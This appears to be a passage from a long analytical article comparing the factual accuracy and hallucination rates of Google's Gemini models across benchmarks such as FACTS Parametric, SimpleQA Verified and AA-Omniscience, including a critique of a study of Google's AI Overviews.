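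On launch day, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini work, attributed the gains more broadly to better pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from its text corpus, and better post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour. He described the jump from Gemini 2.5 to 3 as among the largest his team had seen. Kellogg (2025), reposting the remarks on Bluesky, concluded that Gemini 3 was a much larger model, which Vinyals had not said. Better pre-training could also mean better data, or more passes over the same data.

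### Does a larger model explain it?

Kellogg's thread includes the argument that Gemini 3 Pro's very high accuracy points to a very large model, because larger open-weight models, whose sizes are public, have higher closed-book accuracy but not lower hallucination rates.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) explains in more detail why a model needs more parameters to hold more facts. A model cannot deduce the year a museum opened from other facts, so its parameters must store the year. If the plausible range is 1500 to 2025, identifying the year takes about 9 bits of information. Earlier experiments estimated that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

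Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test 93 open-weight models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active at any one time. Li used the relationship to estimate Gemini 2.5 Pro's size from its accuracy, and found that it had knowledge equivalent to that of an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters (90% interval 0.94 to 9.6 trillion).

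Li does not estimate Gemini 3 Pro's size. He used Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide which questions belonged in the second-hardest grade, which inflated the scores of the whole Gemini 3 family. His figures still allow a rough calculation of how much larger Gemini 3 Pro would have to be if size alone explained its accuracy gains. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a gain of 13.2 points on FACTS Parametric would take nearly seven times as many parameters. But the effect of size varies with question difficulty. In the grade where it was largest, accuracy rose by 29.7 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate a model less than three times as large would be enough. Neither rate comes from FACTS Parametric, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale.

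Li's results make it look unlikely, as a general rule, that better training methods could have achieved the gain without extra parameters. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, a later release date added only 0.13 points a month at a given size, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At that rate, the eight months between the first releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would add about one point.

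Individual models differ widely from the average, however. Llama 3.1-70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, scored like a model about four times its size. Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia heavily post-trained, scored like a model seven times its size, and Llama 4 Scout scored like one a sixth of its size. On Li's average slope, a sevenfold difference in apparent size corresponds to 13.4 points, about the same as Gemini's gain on FACTS Parametric. Training can evidently produce a difference that large between models of equal size, so the gain alone doesn't show how many parameters Google added.

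More reasoning before answering is a weaker explanation for the accuracy gains. In 30 pairs of models that Li tested with and without a reasoning mode, reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, but the changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the most obscure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already a reasoning model, so reasoning could have contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's gains only if it was better or longer.

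New sources of data probably played a limited part. Both tests cover facts that do not change, so a later cutoff date would add few answers. The answers to FACTS Parametric are in Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data, while SimpleQA Verified draws on a much wider range of sources. If Gemini 3 Pro owed its gain mostly to pages missing from its predecessor's training data, it should have improved much more on SimpleQA Verified than on FACTS Parametric. But the share of questions without a right answer fell by similar amounts, 39% on SimpleQA Verified and 36% on FACTS Parametric. This fits better with a model that retained or retrieved more of the data both generations were trained on, whether because it was larger or because Google trained it longer or better.

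### Contamination and Google's role as test author

A model can also score higher because its training data included the test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this possibility soon after the launch. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro could reliably reproduce the canary string from BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests published in 2022. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that test writers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. The post concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of test material.

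The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a follow-up post, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could also reproduce the string, and that the string appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, so a model can learn it without seeing any test questions. The post also reports that Google chooses not to filter by canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google instead removes text containing the test questions themselves, which would catch copies that lack a canary string. The commenter conceded that this method was surely imperfect, and outsiders cannot check how well it works.

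Leaked questions can have a large effect if the training data repeats them often enough. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on dozens of models trained on text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Almost all of the contaminated models predicted the test text better than any amount of clean training would have allowed. The experiment concerned mathematics, and it cannot show how many copies of SimpleQA, if any, Google's crawlers picked up.

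Judging by the dates, test answers could have leaked from the web into Gemini 3 Pro's training data for SimpleQA Verified, but this is very unlikely for FACTS Parametric. OpenAI published the original SimpleQA questions in October 2024, about three months before Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff. Google published the FACTS Parametric questions only after it released Gemini 3 Pro. The similar gains on the two tests are therefore also evidence that leaked SimpleQA answers were not the main cause of the rise to 72.1%.

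Google had the FACTS questions before the benchmark's scores were published in December. Its November launch table gave FACTS scores of 70.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 63.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro across the four tests, compared with 68.8% and 62.1% in December. The table labelled its scores as coming from "held out internal" benchmarks, meaning that Google kept the questions out of training, but readers have to trust Google on this.

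Google's role in making and grading the test could introduce subtler bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers, and a question was kept only if Wikipedia supported its draft answer, so the selection may favour questions that Gemini models interpret as the test writers intended. Later human checks limit this bias but could not restore questions that had already been filtered out. Cheng and colleagues compared grading by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone with grading by a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and found the same trends and rankings. A lenient grader could raise the scores of both Gemini generations, but it would have to favour the newer one heavily to create a 13-point gap between them.

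Artificial Analysis (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark Google did not write, and this is the best reason to believe the gain is real. Google put half of the FACTS questions online in December 2025. For models trained since then, comparing scores on the public and private halves would help detect leakage, but Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the two.

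## The unchanged hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 on AA-Omniscience

Google wrote FACTS Parametric and revised SimpleQA, and on both tests a model loses little or nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience, which is independent of Google, invites models to admit ignorance and deducts a point for each wrong answer. Here too, Gemini 3 Pro gave many more right answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the first published hallucination rate was 88% for both. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

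Jackson and colleagues published the test on 16 November 2025, two days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Google cannot have trained that model on the published questions. They released 600 of the 6,000 questions and keep the rest private.

### What the test asks

The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people increasingly use language models and which together account for 44% of US wages. One sample question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County). Another asks which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first accepted an empty list for one setting of a curve-fitting function (1.5.0).

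An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other recognised publications, and people only reviewed and validated its work. The agent also revised or discarded weak questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer concerns one document rather than the language.

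The team wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tested each question on models from many leading labs and used the results to keep the set difficult. Almost none of the difficulty comes from recent events, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became public in 2025.

The prompt also lets the model say it does not know when it needs more context or tools. It names the topic and asks for only the answer, with no explanation.

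The question about the heating value of coal coke, whose answer is 24.8, shows how each of the four grades affects the published measures.

| Response | Grade | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | Counts as right | +1 | Not in the formula |
| "25" | Partly correct | Counts as not right | 0 | Adds to the denominator only |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Wrong | Counts as not right | −1 | Adds to numerator and denominator |
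| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Abstention | Counts as not right | 0 | Adds to the denominator only |

A nearly right answer and an admission of ignorance therefore have the same effect on all three measures.

Each model takes the test once. When the team ran a sample of models ten times, the standard deviation of the net score was at most half a point on the scale from −100 to 100. Differences of several points between models are therefore not due to variation between runs.

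### Results for the Gemini models

At its release, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53%, a hallucination rate of 88% and a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Other reports put the accuracy at 54%. The three figures are consistent if the accuracy was about 53.7%, since 53.7 − 0.88 × 46.3 is about 13.

Gemini 3 Pro answered about 54% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, or about 40% of all questions, and it declined the remaining roughly 6% or got them partly right.

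Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score of the 40 models tested by then, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) notes that the model led by much more in accuracy than in net score because it had a higher hallucination rate than its rivals. It was 14 points ahead of Grok 4, the previous leader in accuracy, but only 8 points ahead of Claude in net score.

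The next table uses the March 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues' website. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had risen slightly from its launch figure, to 55.9%, and Grok 4's and GPT-5's had risen by one or two points, so it is safer to compare models on figures from the same date. The columns for wrong answers and for partly correct or declined questions are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate. All figures come from the original test, which Artificial Analysis replaced in October 2026 with a harder version 1.1.

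| Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Partly correct or declined (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original release | 25.1 | 52.9 | 22.0 | 71 | −28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, September 2025 | 28.9 | 63.6 | 7.5 | 89 | −35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.0 | 53.3 | 7.7 | 87 | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 91 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.0 | 42.4 | 3.6 | 92 | 12 |
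| GPT-5 | 40.7 | 48.7 | 10.6 | 82 | −8 |
| Grok 4 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 21.0 | 64 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.6 | 32.0 | 30.4 | 51 | 6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not get 61.0% of questions right. It gave wrong answers to 87.4% of those, or 53.3% of all questions. It therefore gave more wrong answers than right ones, while Gemini 3 Pro did the reverse.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 2,340 questions correctly and 3,198 incorrectly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 3,354 correctly and 2,406 incorrectly. Wrong answers fell by 792, or about a quarter. The number of questions declined or answered partly correctly fell from 462 to 240, which accounts for the rest of the gain in correct answers.

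Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro only because it gave more correct ones. By the March figures, its hallucination rate, the share of questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, was slightly higher, at 90.9% compared with 87.4%. Gemini 3 Pro did not get 2,646 questions right. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, it would have made 2,312 errors on them, 94 fewer than it did. With thousands of missed questions per model, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large between the two rates, though it is small beside the differences between companies.

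Gemini 2.5 Flash is an exception. The 88% hallucination rate that The Decoder reports for it at the end of 2025 matches the version Google released in September. The original release had a hallucination rate of 71% when it reasoned before answering. The September version gave 229 more right answers than the original and 641 more wrong ones. Its accuracy improved but its net score got worse, because it answered many questions that the original would have declined or answered only in part.

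Reasoning changed how often the models declined, but not in a consistent direction. Without reasoning, the original Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 93%, and with reasoning it gave 87 fewer right answers and 937 fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro changed in the opposite direction. At its high reasoning setting, it gave 530 more right answers and 289 fewer wrong ones than at its low setting. Its hallucination rate still rose from 85% to 91%, because the number of questions it declined or got partly right halved, so comparing the settings by hallucination rate alone would favor the one with more wrong answers.

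### Gemini 3 Flash

Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 at a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's price per token. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) reported that it had the highest accuracy and net score of any model up to then, but a hallucination rate of 91%. It attributed the net score to more correct answers rather than to declining to answer more often. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly ahead again on accuracy and net score.

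Gemini 3 Flash improved more over the September version of Gemini 2.5 Flash than Gemini 3 Pro did over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Right answers nearly doubled, from 1,734 to 3,240, and wrong answers fell by a third, from 3,817 to 2,546. The hallucination rate still rose by three points. Part of the improvement came from more reasoning, as Gemini 3 Flash got 45.5% of the questions right without it. Artificial Analysis found that, with reasoning, the model needed more than twice as many tokens as its predecessor to complete the firm's full set of tests.

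A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors, because it led them in accuracy and recall rises with size. Gemini 3 Flash then came within two points of Pro's accuracy at a quarter of the price. Price is a poor guide to size, but if Flash is much smaller than Pro, as its name and price suggest, something other than size must have contributed to the accuracy of the Gemini 3 family.

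### Grok 4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1

Grok 4, xAI's flagship model at the time, was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave 940 fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.1 was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave 1,276 fewer wrong answers. When the test launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, so it answered about 31% of all questions wrongly.

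GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 differ far more than Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 do. GPT-5.1 gave 184 fewer right answers than GPT-5 and 1,002 fewer wrong ones. The Decoder misses this change because it attributes GPT-5's accuracy of 39% and hallucination rate of 81% to GPT-5.1. OpenAI may have altered much else between the two models, but the comparison shows that a developer could cut wrong answers by a third while losing few right ones.

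### What 88% and 91% do not mean

Gemini 3 Flash's 91% hallucination rate is more than twice the share of its answers that are wrong. Out of 100 questions on this test, it gets about 54 right and 42 wrong, so 44% of its answers are wrong, excluding partly correct ones. The two measures are easy to confuse. The day after Google released Gemini 3 Flash, a social-media user quoted the 91% figure and asked whether the model was fit for "anything serious". An error rate of 44% is still high, but it applies to questions that Jackson and colleagues picked for their difficulty.

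TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, which embeds the post, correctly says that 91% is not the share of all answers that are false. It then describes the missed questions as ones with no correct answer in the training data or no definitive public source. This cannot be right for the test as a whole, because the GPT-5 agent took every question from a published source. The article also calls the wrong answers "entirely fictional". Some may be, but the grader must also mark "1.5" wrong on the NumPy question, where the answer is 1.5.0.

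VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* clears up the same confusion and explains that the model makes up an answer in 91% of the cases where it does not know one. This is closer to correct and follows Artificial Analysis' own description of the measure, but the test records only what the model answered, not what it knew. Lucky guesses count as right answers and drop out of the formula, so the measure slightly understates how often a model guesses. For example, if a model has no idea about 1,000 questions, declines 500 and guesses on the other 500, getting 100 right, its hallucination rate on these questions is 44% (400 of 900), although it guessed on half of them.

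Specialist publications also made mistakes. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which would total 142% of answers under that definition. An article in The Decoder credits Gemini 3 Pro with "88 percent accuracy in knowledge tests". This is almost certainly the hallucination rate, mislabeled, since The Decoder's separate report on AA-Omniscience gives an accuracy of 53%.

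### Does the choice of questions explain the result?

Selecting hard questions raises every model's error rate, but it may not distort comparisons between models, because all of them are given the same 6,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 have accuracies within four points of one another, but they gave 3,198, 2,258 and 1,922 wrong answers respectively, a spread that difficulty alone cannot explain.

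The selection of questions may have exaggerated the gain from one Gemini generation to the next. Jackson and colleagues do not list the models they used to check difficulty. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of them, they may have removed some questions because that model answered them correctly. Gemini 3 Pro was still unreleased, so it probably wasn't used in the same way. Accuracy rose by 16.9 points on AA-Omniscience, against 13.2 on FACTS Parametric, where only open-weight models were used to filter questions. A few points of the gain could therefore come from the selection. This would not explain the flat hallucination rate, which also stayed almost the same on FACTS Parametric, at 95% and 94%.

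GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions, and Jackson and colleagues concede that the questions' structure and wording may suit OpenAI's models. Any such advantage would have put Google's models at a disadvantage, but Gemini 3 Pro still scored 15 points higher than GPT-5 on accuracy.

### Is the penalty for a wrong answer fair?

The hallucination rate does not depend on the penalty, so this objection concerns only the net score. The harm from a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. Someone trying to remember the name of a court case, who will look it up anyway, loses little from a bad suggestion, but a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a right one does good. The next table shows the scores from the March results recalculated for three penalties. The last column gives the penalty at which the model would score no better than one that declined every question.

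| Model | Half a point off | One point off | Two points off | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 16 | −24 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 12 | −31 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 6 | −26 | 1.17 |
| Grok 4 | 23 | 4 | −34 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 16 | −8 | −57 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | −14 | −68 | 0.73 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores highest in all three columns, so its lead over these models does not depend on setting the penalty for a wrong answer at one point. GPT-5.1 would overtake it at a penalty of about 2.3 points, where both would score well below zero. The sign of the score is much more sensitive to the penalty. With a one-point penalty, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores below zero, which is worse than if it had answered nothing, but with a half-point penalty it scores above zero.

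A model that refuses every question scores zero. This is a sensible result for a model that neither helps nor misleads anyone, and it gives the other scores a fixed point of comparison. It can look like a flaw because such a model is useless, but Jackson and colleagues reply that no model came close to refusing everything. The most reticent one declined 58% of the questions, and the next declined 35%. They also publish accuracy, on which a model that refused every question would score zero out of 100.

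Declining only some questions is a more serious problem. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro declined each question on a coin toss. It would get about 1,170 questions right and 1,599 wrong. Its net score would improve from −14 to −7 and its hallucination rate would fall from 87% to 33%, though it would be no better at recognising which of its answers were wrong. Only its accuracy, which would halve to 19.5%, would reveal the random declining. A low hallucination rate is therefore good evidence of judgement only when accuracy holds up. Accuracy does hold up for Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 in comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so declining at random from the same knowledge cannot explain their lower hallucination rates.

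### Can a Gemini model grade Gemini?

The grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, might be biased towards answers from other Gemini models. Jackson and colleagues chose it over GPT-5 and two open-weight models for its agreement with human graders, but they give no agreement rates. Such a bias would most likely lead the grader to accept some of Gemini's wrong answers, raising Gemini's measured accuracy and lowering its error count, so it probably does not explain the high hallucination rate.

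The grader could also have inflated the rate by marking Gemini's abstentions as wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro's true rate to be as low as Grok 4's 64%, the grader would have had to make this mistake, or misjudge partly correct answers, in about 700 of 2,406 cases. That is hard to believe, because the prompt asks for either a bare answer or a plain admission of ignorance. On SimpleQA Verified, which an OpenAI model graded, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was even higher, at 98%.

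The grader's distinction between correct and partly correct answers is less reliable. Under its instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, because it agrees to the last significant figure. In another example, the answer is 28 and "28.1 million" is only partly correct, because it adds detail. A grader following both examples may treat similar answers differently, which could shift scores slightly. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests, including AA-Omniscience. It reported that more robust grading had raised scores slightly and that the order of models on its overall index was largely the same.

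### How much depends on the prompt?

Jackson and colleagues describe their prompt as an instruction to answer only if confident, but its wording is weaker. It covers what the model should do if it does "not know the answer", but not how sure it has to be, so a model that gives its best guess a 30% chance of being right could reasonably answer. The prompt also doesn't mention that a wrong answer loses a point, so the model has no basis for working out that it should decline when it is less than 50% sure. And because the prompt asks for the answer without an explanation, it discourages replies such as "probably Faulkner County, but I'm not certain".

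Every model received the same prompt, and Claude Opus 4.1 had a hallucination rate of 48% with it, so the wording does not make a high rate inevitable. Gemini's result may still be specific to this wording, since the team reports no trials with a stricter instruction or an explicit penalty. However, the prompt's invitation to decline seems to have had a limited effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model declined 1.1% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, where it received no instruction about declining. On AA-Omniscience, a harder test on which it answered only 39% of the questions fully correctly, it declined at most 7.7%, a figure that includes its partly correct answers.

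## Gemini 3 in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews offer one way to measure how often Gemini errs when it can look things up, which closed-book tests cannot show. An AI Overview is a summary that appears above the ordinary results for some Google searches. A Gemini model writes it using web pages and links to its sources. The New York Times commissioned Oumi, an AI start-up, to check how often these summaries are right. Oumi entered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google Search in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The newspaper published the results in April 2026.

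Oumi's comparison differs from the closed-book comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Just ask anything*, which announced the switch, identifies the new default only as "Gemini 3". Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) dates the change to late January. It adds that Google had begun using Gemini 3 Pro a week earlier, but only for some complex queries from paying subscribers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that the February searches probably used the smaller Flash model. Between the two rounds, Google may also have changed how it finds and selects pages, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

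### How Oumi checked the overviews

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how a program ran each search, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. The program then collected the passages that the overview cited. Many of Google's links open a page at a particular passage. Oumi analysed an overview only if all its links did this and the program could find every passage.

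GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's reference answer. HallOumi++, an unreleased version of Oumi's AI claim checker HallOumi, judged whether the cited passages supported each statement in the overview. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, mistakenly describes HallOumi as the judge of accuracy.

GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ checked every statement, so an overview that gave the right answer and added one unsupported detail counted as correct but not fully supported. Webb calls unsupported statements hallucinations even if they are true, which differs from how Artificial Analysis uses the word.

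### More correct answers and less support for them

The accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. The 91% is based on the 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess, which covered 37% of the questions it searched for. Of these overviews, 630 were correct and fully supported, 842 were correct but contained at least one unsupported statement, and 137 were wrong. If Gemini 3 answered only 80% of the other 2,717 questions correctly, its accuracy on the whole set would be 84%.

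The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. According to Webb, Oumi obtained usable overviews in both rounds for 158 questions, and these figures are shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones. The last row of the table recalculates them as shares of the correct answers.

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
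| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported statement | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct answers without full support | 42% | 60% |

The number of overviews with wrong answers fell by about eight, which could be due to chance. The number with an unsupported statement rose by about 30, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Full support is a strict standard because a single unsupported statement disqualifies an overview. The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 statements, about three each, and HallOumi++ classified 67% of them as supported.

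Oumi also gave HallOumi++ the cited passages rather than the whole pages, so a fact stated elsewhere on a linked page could count as unsupported. The 56% figure therefore does not establish that the linked pages failed to support the answer in that many cases. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared overviews with the full text of the cited pages and found 11.0% of 98,020 claims unsupported, against Oumi's 33%. It used trending searches and a different AI checker, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from Oumi's use of passages.

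### Abstentions went unrecorded

Oumi graded each overview as correct or incorrect, with no category for abstention, so an overview that reported finding no answer would presumably have counted as incorrect. The 9% is therefore an upper limit on wrong answers, leaving grading errors aside. Without a count of abstentions, nobody can calculate a hallucination rate comparable with the 88% or 91% on AA-Omniscience.

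Google Search can also abstain by showing no overview. Google says overviews should appear only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". When no overview appeared, Oumi's program waited a minute and searched again, several times if necessary. If Google had withheld an overview because of low confidence, the retries could have replaced that abstention with an answer. Webb does not report how often this happened.

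Google may often have left out the overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026, and Google displayed an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The share was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how" but 47.9% for those beginning with "who", which are more like SimpleQA's questions. Google may have left out overviews for reasons other than doubt, such as a sensitive topic or a query that ordinary results already answered well.

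### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". Google's first complaint was that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, and Haas and colleagues at Google had documented such errors months earlier. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty, which matters much more when a model misses only 9%. In a sample of 1,609 overviews, 3% is 48, about a third of the 137 that GPT-5 marked wrong. If all 48 were correct answers marked wrong, Gemini's accuracy was about 94%.

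Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version, SimpleQA Verified, differ by no more than about three points. This is a weak defence, because Haas and colleagues also removed easy questions, which offset much of the effect of their corrections. A three-point difference would also equal a third of the errors that Oumi found.

Google also objected that SimpleQA's questions are unlike what people search for. Maarten Sap, a language-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz the objection was "somewhat valid", but defended outside testing through the ordinary search page because researchers have no other option. Ordinary lookups are probably easier than SimpleQA's, but other searches are harder to answer well. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and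 graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. Google's objection is a reason not to apply the 9% to other searches, but it does not show that the true error rate is lower.

The third complaint was that Oumi had used "one AI to grade another". Google does this too on FACTS Parametric, and Wei and colleagues' hand check found that an AI grader rarely errs when it compares a short answer with a reference. The complaint is stronger against HallOumi++, which was used to judge whether a passage supports a statement.

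Oumi's staff checked their AI judges by hand on a small sample. Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 accurate overviews, which are too few to rule out an error rate several points higher. Agnoli and colleagues tested the older, public HallOumi on 100 statements from health overviews and agreed with it on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, they found support for a statement that HallOumi had marked unsupported.

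Those 16 were about a quarter of the 67 statements that the human coders considered supported. A checker that wrongly rejects a quarter of supported statements will fail more than half of fully supported three-statement overviews, if its mistakes are independent. HallOumi++ may be much better than its predecessor, but even a moderate error rate can substantially inflate a figure like 56%. A checker that was equally strict in both rounds would not by itself produce a rise from 37% to 56%, so the trend is more reliable than either percentage.

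### The 28% attributed to Google's own test

Landymore writes in *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale* that Google's internal analysis found Gemini 3 giving incorrect information 28% of the time. Sims adds in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Gemini 3 was not using Google Search in that analysis, and calls the errors hallucinations.

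The figure almost certainly comes from Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, which leaves 27.9%. The other scores that Google DeepMind published for the model do not match it. Its accuracy on FACTS Parametric leaves 23.6%, and its average over the four FACTS tests leaves 31.2%. Google ran SimpleQA Verified itself, but the questions are public and Google had announced the score in November 2025, so "internal analysis" is misleading.

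The remaining 28% includes questions that the model declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro probably declined few, but subtracting accuracy from 100% in the same way would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 an error rate of about 71%, even though it declines most of the questions. The 28% is also not an estimate of how often AI Overviews are wrong, because they use search.

### Estimates of wrong answers per hour

The most widely repeated claim was that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Sims puts the number at more than 57 million, a tenth of the 571 million searches Google handles in an hour, based on about 5 trillion a year. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that overviews are wrong as often on everyday searches as on SimpleQA. It also counts everything GPT-5 marked incorrect as a wrong answer, including any abstentions and any correct answers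 to faulty questions.

The first assumption is false, as Ortiz notes. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a lower figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year. A 9% error rate would produce that many if half of all searches had an overview. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 13.7% of the trending searches they studied, but half of those searches were about sports. Agnoli and colleagues found them on 96.4% of their health questions. The share for all Google searches could differ from both.

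| Searches with an overview | Wrong overviews | Wrong answers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| 13.7% | 1% | 0.8 million |

The 1% in the last row is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the error rate on a representative sample of searches. The estimates differ by a factor of about 70, and "millions an hour" is plausible but unproven. None of the estimates compares overviews with what people would otherwise have read, and The Decoder points out that ordinary search results contain errors too.

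### What search supplies and what it leaves to the model

Search mainly helps with facts that a model cannot recall. In AI Overviews, Gemini 3 failed on 9% of Oumi's questions, while Gemini 3 Pro without search failed on 28% of SimpleQA Verified. The questions and probably the models differed, so the gap only roughly indicates the effect of search. Every SimpleQA question has an answer on a web page, because its writers had to link to one, so Oumi's test could not measure how overviews respond when the web holds no answer.

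Some errors remained even when Google had found the right page. The Decoder recounts three examples from the New York Times. Asked about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to a site that lists him as a member but wrote in the overview that there was no record of his induction. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. For the Bob Marley Museum, the sources disagreed about the opening year, and Google gave 1987 instead of 1986.

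In the first two errors, the model had the right site but misread it, so better retrieval would not have prevented them. In the third, the sources conflicted, and the model had to decide which to trust or report the conflict. The same kind of failure occurs in ordinary searches. Xu and colleagues found that 2.7% of the claims in the overviews they studied contradicted a page the overview cited, though some of these claims were live figures, such as temperatures, that had changed before the researchers saved the page.

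Search also does not guarantee that Gemini answers from the pages it finds. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited sources supported an overview and how accurate and complete the overview was. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Gemini may be answering largely from memory, or it may be writing an answer first and then looking for matching pages, but Agnoli and colleagues could not tell which.

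Greater reliance on memory would also fit Oumi's results, in which correct answers and unsupported statements increased together. Longer overviews or changes in how Google selects the cited passages could also explain them. But if Gemini 3 answers from memory even when it is given web pages, it still has to assess whether the recalled information is reliable, as it does on a closed-book test.

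## How Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 cut wrong answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the first of Google's leading models to decline many of the questions it could not answer. Its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test that encourages models to say when they don't know, was 50%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier. Its accuracy hardly changed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reported 53% accuracy on release and a net score 17 points above Gemini 3 Pro's.

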